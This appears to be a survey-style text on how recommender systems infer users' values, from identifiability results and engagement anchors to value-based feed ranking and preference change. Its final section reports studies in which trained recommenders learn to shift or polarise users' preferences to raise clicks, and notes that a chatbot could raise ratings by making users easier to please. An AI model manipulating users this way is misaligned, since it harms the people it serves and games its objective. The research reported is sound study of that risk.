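In the first row Ruth values the clip more, while in the last she values the lesson more but usually gives in to the clip. Observing a million more choices would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not show which row is correct. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that different values of the unknown quantities predict exactly the same data.

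The last column shows why asking Ruth can help. Its figures are based on the assumption that her survey answers are still a little noisy but no longer affected by temptation. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to the first and last rows, and Ruth says the lesson is worth more. That answer is 3.2 times as probable under the last row as under the first, so the probability of the last row rises from 50% to 76%. Three such answers, if independent, would raise it to 97%.

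The calculation assumes that Ruth's answer is unbiased. If she instead felt no temptation, preferred the clip by 1.39, and had a bias of 2 towards giving the respectable answer, she would still say "lesson" 65% of the time, just as she would if she were tempted but candid. The survey adds an equation but also an unknown, her bias, so inferring her preference still requires an assumption about one of the unknowns.

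### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, there is a planner that connects the two. Ruth's behaviour is therefore compatible with each of these descriptions:

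- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Nobody would accept the first or third description, and the second is revealed preference taken to its limit. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but this does not exclude the absurd descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and the absurd ones do very well by that measure. Any adequate description of Ruth must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible description also gives one of nearly the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

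A sensible description of someone's values probably needs more information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The description has to specify how much of each choice to attribute to effects like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, because nobody has written a full, sensible description whose length could be measured. They prove the earlier steps, given a reasonable choice of programming language.

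The observer in their argument already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. A system needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Formally, answering a survey is one more action, so the theorem applies to it too. Survey answers help only because it is plausible that people's considered reports follow their values more closely than their clicks do.

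A narrower result concerns people who misjudge their own experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who tries several options and gradually learns which she enjoys. Suppose she enjoys 30% of the clips from some source but misremembers half of the others as enjoyable. She will behave exactly like a user who remembers correctly and enjoys 65% of them (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). The paper proves that an observer who sees only their choices can't do better than chance at telling the two users apart.

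They also find a case in which experimenting succeeds. Some users show a form of confirmation bias: they discount bad experiences only when they already expect good ones. If the system deliberately gives users a run of bad outcomes, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough bias stays with it. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user expects, and running it would require a platform to make people's feeds worse. It is still unknown whether confirmation bias can be detected by observation alone.

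Another approach is to change how much each choice counts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives every comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the person's choice, and a high estimate leads to a low β. In Ruth's case, suppose the model assigned β = 0.1 to each choice of a clip and 0.9 to each choice of a lesson. The best-fitting value difference would then be about −1.3, in favour of the lesson, although she chose the clip four times as often.

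Horter and colleagues found that models trained this way gave fewer biased answers, even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one in the training data. But their test questions had right answers, such as whether an event can be less probable than the same event combined with another. The choice between a clip and a lesson has no agreed answer, so the result would depend on how the judge rates clips, and the judge would supply the normative assumption.

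### One signal as an anchor

In 2020, Twitter had the usual difficulty of choosing ranking weights for clicks, likes, replies and other behaviours. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replaced the weights with an estimate of the probability that a user valued an item, given everything she did with it. They used three days of data on how millions of users responded to algorithmic notifications recommending tweets. In their model, value is a hidden yes-or-no variable, connected to the data by one behaviour called the anchor. They chose tapping "See less often" as the anchor and assumed that a user who taps it never values the notification.

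A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a system can use an anchor to interpret other behaviours. Suppose 10% of people who open a notification they don't value then tap "See less often", and people who value it never do. If only 1% of those who open it and then reply tap the button, about a tenth of the repliers didn't value the notification. The system can make the same calculation for any other behaviour or combination of behaviours.

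This works only if a tap on "See less often" is equally strong evidence whatever the user did beforehand, and if the model correctly describes which behaviours lead to which. An early version of the model failed the second condition, and most behaviours, including clicks, appeared to be evidence *against* value. People often open a notification to see what it is before tapping "See less often", so those who had clicked were more likely to tap the button. Adding that link to the model changed the estimates greatly.

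| Behaviour | Probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Staying more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so in the final model each of these behaviours is evidence of value. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through a notification on her phone's home screen (0.906), but it added no evidence beyond the click if she was already in the app (0.641).

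The 10% in the simplified example represents a quantity the researchers could not observe, because it depends on how many notifications people don't value. They estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Milli and colleagues call this a heuristic and warn that it could be circular, because if Twitter had built the algorithm to attract clicks, the comparison would count the extra clicks as signs of value.

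They evaluated the model by checking whether its estimates had the expected order, with a like counting for more than a click, for instance. This agreement is weak support because they had also revised the model when its estimates looked wrong. They recommended comparing the estimates with survey answers, but did not do so. The model would work poorly for Ruth, who argues under outrage clips and never taps "See less often", because a reply without a tap is strong evidence of value in this model. It would miss her regrets because an anchor captures only those that people act on.

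### Whether people come back

A user's decision to return may reveal more than what she does once she is there. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two-selves model of the previous chapter, in which an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 share control. In that model, the user either comes or stays away altogether. Agarwal and colleagues let her visits become more or less frequent, depending on what her past sessions were like:

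rate of visits = μ + Σ [a₁k₁exp(−k₁s) + a₂k₂exp(−k₂s)]

The baseline rate is μ, and the sum runs over all her earlier sessions, each of which ended some time s ago. Each session causes, on average, a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through its usefulness. The rates at which these two effects fade are k₁ and k₂. In most of the simulations k₁ was 4 and k₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the effect of impulse had fallen to 2% of its initial strength and the effect of usefulness to 37%.

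The system uses the times of a user's visits and the items she saw on each to estimate two hidden profiles of her tastes, one for what draws her in on impulse and one for what she finds useful. It chooses the profiles that make her pattern of visits most probable, then ranks items by the second profile alone. To separate the two, the method relies on the assumption that impulse fades faster than usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, enough data will determine both profiles, as long as the sessions are varied enough and their content doesn't depend on when she visited before. Real feeds may well break the last condition, since they respond to a user's history.

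The tests used simulated users whose behavior followed the model. Ranking by the inferred profile gave them the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both profiles, which stood in for engagement, gave them about half as much, even when the two profiles conflicted only slightly. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need some 280 years to produce as many, although the researchers suggest pooling data from similar people.

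When the two effects faded at the same rate, the system could no longer tell the profiles apart. Habit is a worse problem because it may fade slowly. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which someone's visits may have little to do with how good recent visits were. If outrage clips have given Ruth a lasting habit of opening the app, the method will attribute her visits to usefulness and show her more outrage clips. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated, so the method may still serve most users better than optimizing for engagement.

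Asking people whether they intend to return avoids some of the wait to see whether they do. In the Meta study *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues developed survey questions that measure this intention for individual pieces of content. An intention is closer to a considered judgement than a visit is, though people can intend to go back to something they would rather give up.

### Inferring satisfaction from the next click

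*MTRec* (2025), by researchers at Huawei and several universities, uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a user's private satisfaction after each item, which it calls the mental reward. It uses ordinary logs of what each user saw and whether they responded positively, for example by clicking. To infer mental reward from these logs, it assumes that users act to maximise their total mental reward over time.

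The method first estimates Q, the value of an action including everything that follows from it. It then subtracts the value of the situation the action leads to:

mental reward = Q(this action) − γ × (value of the next situation)

where γ (gamma) is a discount on the future. What remains is the satisfaction from the action itself. Because the same item may please someone on one day and not on the next, the researchers estimate a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. They then train an ordinary recommendation model to predict clicks as before, with an additional term that favours items with high estimated rewards.

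This method can catch some misleading clicks. If Ruth opens an article with a sensational headline, dislikes it and avoids the topic afterwards, her later behaviour is evidence that the first click didn't reflect what she values. But the method assumes that she is maximising her satisfaction, with some randomness in her choices, and doesn't account for temptation. If she watches one outrage clip after another, that assumption implies that she is satisfied.

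The researchers added the mental reward to eight existing models and tested them on Amazon review data for books and electronics. The models became slightly better at ranking items that users responded to above items they did not. For one model, DIN, the chance of ordering such a pair correctly rose from 85.2% to 85.4% on electronics. A second score, which is higher when a model predicts clicks throughout long user histories, rose much more, from 0.60 to 0.87. In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, click rates rose from 54% to 68% with one learning algorithm and from 71% to 91% with another. The researchers had trained the reward model for that test on 100,000 simulated sessions selected for their high click rates.

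They also ran a week-long test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, where average viewing time rose by about 7% compared with a model trained on clicks. They did not survey the viewers, so it is unknown whether satisfaction rose, and the two-selves model shows how viewing time can rise while users become worse off. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of satisfaction to compare with their estimates. As indirect support, they note that many actual clicks received low estimated rewards, which they interpret as clicks that users regretted, but errors in the model could produce the same pattern.

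### Learning from survey answers

Platforms can also ask some users directly and train a model to predict what the others would have said. Meta did this for Facebook's short videos, with the results described in the previous chapter. Viewers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the engineers reduced each answer to a yes or no before training. The resulting model identified 66% of the videos that viewers considered good matches, compared with 45% for the company's earlier rules. Meta adds the prediction to its value model as another term, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest. It also uses the prediction earlier, to choose which videos to rank.

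At TikTok, Deng and Xiong (2024) proposed using in-feed surveys to find content that people would rather not have seen. Users give much less negative feedback than positive, so a system that learns from whatever feedback it receives will tend to neglect the negative feedback.

The method assumes that answers reflect value and that the people who answer can stand in for those who don't. On Kuaishou, the Chinese platform in the previous chapter, users answer the satisfaction question on fewer than one view in 10,000, and their answers may be unrepresentative. If half of all viewers are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied respond, two-thirds of the answers will be positive. Meta gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups, which corrects for differences between groups the company can recognise. This weighting would not help if satisfied people were twice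 as likely to respond within every group. Meta lists bias in its survey sampling among the problems it still has to reduce.

Most users never answer surveys, so the model has to infer their satisfaction from the answers of people who behave like them, which is a further problem for users with unusual values. If most people who finish outrage clips and comment on them say that the clips match their interests, the model will predict the same for Ruth, unless something else in her data distinguishes her from them or she answers surveys often enough herself.

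### Profiles that users can correct

A system can also store what it has inferred as a written profile. Most recommenders represent a user as a long list of numbers that she could not interpret. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a short description in ordinary language. One model would write the description from the user's ratings, reviews or behaviour, and she could edit it freely. A second model would choose items using only the description, so no hidden record of a preference she had deleted could affect her recommendations.

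In one illustration, a user has rated nine films. He likes films such as *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Star Trek* and *Kill Bill*, and dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. In the first summary of his tastes, he likes science fiction and films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, which leads to recommendations such as *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. He removes the line about prisons and explains that he dislikes drunken behaviour but is fine with more refined romantic comedies. He adds that he avoids violence unless the cinematography is great, and that he prefers hopeful science fiction, especially at the end of the week. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*.

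The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows what words can add. Many other descriptions fit the nine ratings about as well as "likes prison films", and the user can rule most of them out in a minute. He can also state a wish that contradicts his past behaviour. Ruth could write that she is learning the guitar and wants to stop watching strangers behave badly, which no amount of viewing data could have shown.

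This approach assumes that people can recognise and describe what they value, and will take the trouble to do so. Radlinski and colleagues emphasise that editing must be easy and must visibly improve the recommendations, or few people will bother. A longer profile can be more accurate but takes more effort to check. People may also describe the tastes they think they ought to have, as they may in surveys. Some platforms now accept instructions in plain language, and a later chapter considers how well such controls work. Even when people describe what they want, the system still has to infer some of what they mean. If Ruth asks for "fewer" outrage clips, for example, it has to guess whether she means five a day or none.

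## Ranking by named values instead of predicted preferences

The methods in the previous chapter estimate which items a person would prefer. A platform can instead name a quality it considers important, such as accuracy or kindness, label every item for that quality, and rank the items by their labels. Because a label describes the item and not the viewer, it can count against a video she would certainly watch, or in favour of one she would scroll past.

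### How companies add a value to a ranking

Several large platforms already worked this way by 2021, a practice that Stray and colleagues call "values engineering". Designers first identify a quality that they want more or less of. They then find a way to detect it, usually by asking people to label examples and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, they adjust the ranking to make the quality more or less common.

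The best-documented case is clickbait. Facebook at first looked at dwell time and the ratio of clicks to shares. These measures missed a lot, even though clickbait is a fairly simple and uncontroversial concept. The classifiers that Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained worked better, which Stray and colleagues attribute to more human feedback and a more flexible model. The labels behind these classifiers record whether an item has one particular quality, unlike the comparisons used in reward modelling.

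Engineers can use a classifier like this at three points. During training, they can add avoiding clickbait to the ranking model's training goals. Before a launch, they can measure how much clickbait each proposed change would produce and favour the changes that reduce it. While the system is running, they can remove individual items or lower their scores. The value model in the first chapter lowers scores. Its classifier gave Ruth's outrage clip a 5% chance of being clickbait. At 8%, the clip would have lost another 0.3 points, and the guitar lesson would have ranked first with the same predictions about Ruth.

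Other qualities are harder to define. Spotify counted a playlist as "fair" if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. A computer can check that, but a musician might think fairness has more to do with pay. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it treated as a proxy for well-being. By the time of the 2021 paper, Facebook had published nothing on whether well-being had improved.

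Stray and colleagues object that users have rarely taken part in any of the three steps. Each new quality also needs months or years of research, labelling and training, so a company can address only a few.

### Nineteen values and a set of sliders

Language models have removed much of this work because they can label a post from a written definition with few or no examples. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to let people choose the values in their X feeds.

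They took their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which includes 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and personal security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for all people, have similar motives, and opposite values, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers wanted a list that described such conflicts because a feed can't put everything first.

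OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how strongly each post supported each of the 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). It received the post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two worked examples. The researchers checked its ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had also rated. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while one person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model therefore predicted the typical reader's rating about as well as another reader would. Because readers differed this much from one another, no single set of labels will suit everyone.

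The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₉r₁₉

Here r₁ is the post's rating on the first value and w₁ is the user's weight for it. Posts with equal scores keep X's original order, so a user who leaves every weight at zero sees the engagement ranking.

Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 1 to "independent thoughts", which the interface defines as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. She gives 0.5 to caring and −0.5 to novelty. The ratings below are invented.

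| Value | Ruth's weight | Outrage clip | Guitar lesson | Friend's post about nursing her mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thoughts | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Caring | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Novelty | −0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **−2** | **4** | **2.5** |

The clip ranks last, however likely Ruth is to watch it. But this could change if she also gave a weight of 1 to "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. The clip shows a man shouting at a waiter, with a caption calling for better manners, so a model might reasonably rate it 5 for respect. That would raise its score to 3 and put it above her friend's post, so Ruth would get a clip she wanted to avoid even though the label was correct.

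The scale also gives a post that attacks a value 0, the same score as a post unrelated to that value. If Ruth gives a positive weight to tolerance, tolerant posts rise, but a bigoted post and a weather forecast tie. A negative weight would only push the tolerant posts down. A weighted sum also can't express conditions, such as wanting to see caring and social stability together, and only in political posts.

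### Whether people recognised the result

The first experiment tested one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 people in the United States installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, and completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, they saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, drawn from the same pool of roughly 270. One was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a value the participant had rated highly. They were asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

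People were right 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 52% of the rounds. Accuracy was 90% for caring, 62% for independent actions, and 47% for respect, which is no better than guessing, although only 17 rounds tested respect.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves. The researchers randomly allowed them to move one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants then tried to pick out the feed of new posts that followed their settings. Those who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed several succeeded 61.5% of the time. By the same rough correction for guessing, recognition fell from 45% of rounds to 23%. Most of the drop came with the second slider, and further sliders made little difference. The researchers had not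 planned to compare one slider with several. They had planned to test for a steady decline as people changed more sliders, and that test found no significant trend.

Recognition shows that the settings have a visible effect, which many controls on real platforms fail to achieve, but a person can recognise a feed without wanting to read it. Each participant also used the system only once, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would keep choosing such a feed.

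The researchers also measured how far the new order departed from X's. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If one feed shows posts A, B, C and another shows B, A, C, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The 47 people who could move every slider produced 188 feeds over four rounds, and the mean τ was 0.06. Ignoring ties, the two rankings therefore put about 53% of pairs in the same order.

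Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The τ alone is weak evidence for this, because a random shuffle of the posts would also give a figure near zero. X had also chosen every post in the pool for its predicted engagement, so the pool left out the posts on which the two methods might have differed or agreed most. The content of the feeds is more informative. In X's order, values with a personal focus, especially pleasure and novelty, appeared much more strongly than values with a social focus. Re-ranking by the sliders most boosted values such as caring, equality and tolerance.

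A participant's slider settings correlated only moderately with their answers to the personal values questionnaire, at 0.39 on average. Interviews with 13 other people suggest some reasons. One turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down, because on Twitter people would "amplify the worst part of it". People can have good reasons to want different values in a particular feed from the ones they hold, so a platform shouldn't set the weights from a personality test.

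### A library of 78 values

Several of the same researchers had earlier tried a much longer list in *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its 145 entries came from six existing lists, three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommenders, and ranged from "wisdom" and "equality" to "adding humor" and "spam, reposts, bots".

They removed values that a model couldn't detect in a single post, which left 111. They then labelled posts from 100 people's feeds and merged values that usually appeared together (a correlation of at least 0.6), keeping whichever came first on the list. This left 78. The browser extension rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has selected, multiplies the ratings by the user's weights and adds up the results, as in the later system. Re-ranking about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds.

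After trying both, 10 of 12 interviewees preferred the full library to one of the six original lists. In a larger experiment, 257 people re-ranked their feeds with either the full library or a single list. Even the least popular of the 78 values attracted 32% of people with the full library, and most values attracted fewer than half. The full library also changed what people asked for. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a single list and 0.07 among people with the full library. The researchers suggest that people with the full library found more exact terms, such as "tolerance" or "broadminded".

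The longer list is more precise but has less structure. Kolluri and colleagues don't model which values conflict, whereas Schwartz's circle does. They also didn't test whether people could pick out their own feed from an unlabelled pair, and the later results suggest that this would be hard for someone who adjusts dozens of values. One value they removed was "diversity of content", because no single post can be diverse, so a user who wants a balanced feed can't ask for one.

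### Are preferences the right target?

A slider setting is still a stated preference, but about qualities instead of items. Some researchers argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference contains too little information to represent a value, because it records only that one option is better than another, not why.

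Suppose Ruth prefers a guitar lesson to an outrage clip. If her reason is that she wants to learn, she would probably also like a talk on music theory. If her reason is that outrage clips make her think badly of strangers, a gentle comedy might suit her as well as the lesson. Her preference alone doesn't show which of these a system should recommend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what people value, but maximising preference satisfaction is the wrong goal.

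Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may consider neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. This objection also applies to the value-based rankers. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, four points of security are worth one point of tradition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such exchange rates in narrow settings where people readily make trade-offs, such as grocery shopping. Those settings probably include ordering twenty posts for this evening, but they don't include deciding what someone reads for the next ten years.

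They propose instead to align each system with normative standards for how a system in its role should behave. They argue that chatbot training already works this way, because the people who compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. On their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and leaves hard choices to her. It puts her values ahead of her passing requests when the two conflict, allows those values to change, and doesn't manipulate her or harm others. They also argue that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards. The paper doesn't work out an equivalent role for feeds, where a news service and a music service would presumably need different standards.

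*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same critique and adds that preference data are fixed at collection, so they go out of date as users and the world change. Slider settings have the same weakness unless people update them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which record what a value is about, how it relates to other values and what justifies it. Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes as well as evaluates. "Honest" is thick because it tells you something about a person's conduct, while "good" is thin. The paper uses recommenders to show how, without thick models, information about what a user wants is lost in stages. Her wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, then a count of daily active users in the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the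 market.

Edelman and colleagues argue that repairing preferences by excluding those that come from addiction or ignorance requires somebody to decide what counts as addiction or as being well informed, and that this can't be determined from the preferences themselves. They are equally critical of writing values down as plain text. An instruction to "be helpful" leaves open whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and a slogan may express loyalty to a group more than a value.

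Their main example of a thick model is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who first cites a biblical prohibition may, on reflection, say she would look for ways to connect the girl with trusted, more experienced people. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

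A thick model might record that Ruth avoids outrage clips because she wants to think well of strangers. A recommender using that model could then distinguish a clip that mocks a stranger from one in which a stranger apologises, a distinction a slider for "respect" might miss. No such recommender exists yet, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

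In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on value alignment and recorded how each treated values.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% |
| Did not say which group's values they meant | 91% |
| Described values thickly | 3% |

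The researchers' search method probably raised some of these figures. They collected papers that cited four influential works, all of which trained AI systems on human preferences. A search that began with political philosophy or design research would have found different habits. The last figure is also the least reliable, because pairs of readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account was thick or thin, compared with 86% on whether it relied on preferences. The review supports the limited conclusion that researchers in the tradition behind today's chatbots seldom explain what they mean by values.

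### Who chooses the values?

Naming values gives designers more to decide. They have to choose which values to list, define each one, pick the model that labels posts and set the defaults. Each choice can steer users without their noticing.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues renamed Schwartz's "interpersonal conformity" as "respect", with advice from a cultural psychologist, because people found some of the original terms hard to understand. But a person who would turn "conformity" down might well turn "respect" up. The labels also carry assumptions. The researchers warn that language models tend to reflect Western values, and note that all their participants lived in the United States. In Alexandria, new users first see five values, including "a world at peace" and "collectivism", and the extension bases its next suggestions on their answers. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect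 which values people go on to explore.

Thick models require even more judgement, because they need a theory of what counts as a value. On one theory that Edelman and colleagues discuss, acquiring wealth doesn't count, because it is only a means to other things. But wealth is on Schwartz's list, and one Alexandria participant who had only a single list complained that it lacked "great wealth accumulation". A system built on that theory would exclude wealth from this participant's values, even though he considers it one of them.

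The best argument for ranking by preferences is that it protects users from paternalism, in which someone overrides their choices for their own good. The designer doesn't need to decide whether wealth, piety or outrage is worth wanting, and people who disagree with the designer still get what they choose. This protection matters most to people whose values are unpopular with the engineers. With value labels, a platform or government could promote its own morality to millions of people.

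Critics of preferences share this fear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to optimise everyone's combined preferences, since its developers would have to decide how to compare and weigh them. Edelman and colleagues say a thick model should work like a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The wealth example shows that it is hard to limit form without also influencing content.

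The argument is also weaker for recommenders than it appears. Clicks are choices among items that a platform has selected, and engineers decide how much a click or a comment counts. The engagement feeds in the slider experiment already favoured pleasure and novelty, although nobody had asked the users whether they wanted that. Ranking by behaviour hides the designer's judgements more than it removes them. Named values at least let users see and dispute those judgements.

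Users' protection, then, is their power to overrule the designer. They should be able to read the definitions, change the weights, correct a label and return to the ordinary feed. Both research teams let users change the weights, but both also consider limiting this because they worry that people will shut out opposing views. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could keep each user's settings within a certain range of the population's, so that nobody could completely suppress a competing value. That may be good for public debate, but it overrides the user's choice for the sake of others, so it needs a justification other than that the feed serves her values.

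It is also unclear who should maintain the list. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" to which anyone could contribute, and ask whether a committee should review each entry or accept everything that follows a few rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the affected people negotiate and, where that is impractical, would use the norms those people would hypothetically agree on. On a commercial platform, the designer would probably again be the one to work out what those norms are.

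## How recommenders change the preferences they learn

Most preference learning treats a user's tastes as fixed, but what people watch affects what they come to like. If Ruth sees a lot of outrage clips, she may come to like them more and watch more of them, which gives the system more evidence that she likes them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe this as a feedback loop. Preferences shape behaviour, but people also often develop a new preference after the behaviour.

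A preference shift is any change in what a user likes, whatever its cause. Many shifts are harmless or welcome, as when a music service introduces someone to a band she comes to love. But shifts make a platform's data hard to interpret. If a system gets better at predicting a user's clicks, it may have learned more about her, or she may have become more predictable.

### Side effects and incentives

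A myopic recommender, which shows whatever the user is most likely to respond to now regardless of later effects, can change the user's preferences as a side effect. Suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of watching an outrage clip and a 50% chance of watching a guitar lesson, and each outrage clip she is shown raises her chance of watching the next one by ten percentage points, up to 90%. A myopic recommender keeps showing her outrage clips, and by the fourth her chance of watching is 90%. It would have picked the same clips even if they had no effect on her.

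Now suppose her initial chance of watching a clip is only 40%. A myopic recommender would show her ten lessons and expect five views. A system trained to maximise total views over ten items would do better with clips:

0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (5 × 0.9) = 7.5

It loses a little at the start, but Ruth's new taste for clips more than makes up for it.

This objective has an influence incentive, meaning that every policy that maximises it makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. A policy is a rule for choosing what to show, given what has happened so far. The definition also covers the myopic example, because any ranker that maximised immediate views would show Ruth the clips and so change her tastes. But changing her tastes is a means to a higher score only under the long-run objective.

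Recommenders can change preferences a lot purely as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analysed a common type of recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed, in a setting where they drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the recommender still learned the population's preferences correctly. But when it rarely tried anything other than what had worked before, it could polarise those preferences.

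### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training can reward machine learning systems for influencing their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, as its designers intended, or by making its users easier to predict.

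Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive hidden if a learning system does not act on it. Myopic training, which rewards a system only for immediate results, is one way to hide the incentive to change users, but their experiments show that it can fail. In one test, an agent could repeatedly take an action that lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward on the next step by a full point. A myopic agent should never take this action, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did.

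The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. Agents in large populations often learned to give up the half point. Each agent was still training on immediate reward, but selection favoured agents whose earlier choices had improved their current situation. One simple learning algorithm also learned to give up the half point in three of five runs without any selection.

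In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate but also shifted users' interests more. Because the researchers programmed the simulated users to become more interested in topics they were shown, the experiment shows only that the training method can amplify such an effect. A company might run into the same problem if it trained several myopic rankers and kept whichever had the best retention after six months.

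In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that plan ahead. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Their simulated recommender chose 30 political posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click posts from their own side, an assumption loosely based on research into polarisation. The recommender was rewarded for clicks and learned a strategy with three phases:

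- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user's reactions to find out which side they were on.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, and the reverse for right-wing users. Each such post gave up about 0.3 expected clicks with the strong-left user.
- In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click.

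The recommender did not polarise centrists, whose preferences it could not move. The polarising strategy also earned little more reward than a simple one that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful. Yet training repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy, so a designer can't assume that a recommender will tamper with preferences only where doing so brings a large gain.

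Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise whenever a system is trained on human feedback. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings could earn higher ratings by giving better answers or by making its users easier to please. Their experiments did not include language models, so they give a reason to test chatbots for this influence but do not show that it occurs.

### Predicting a shift before launch

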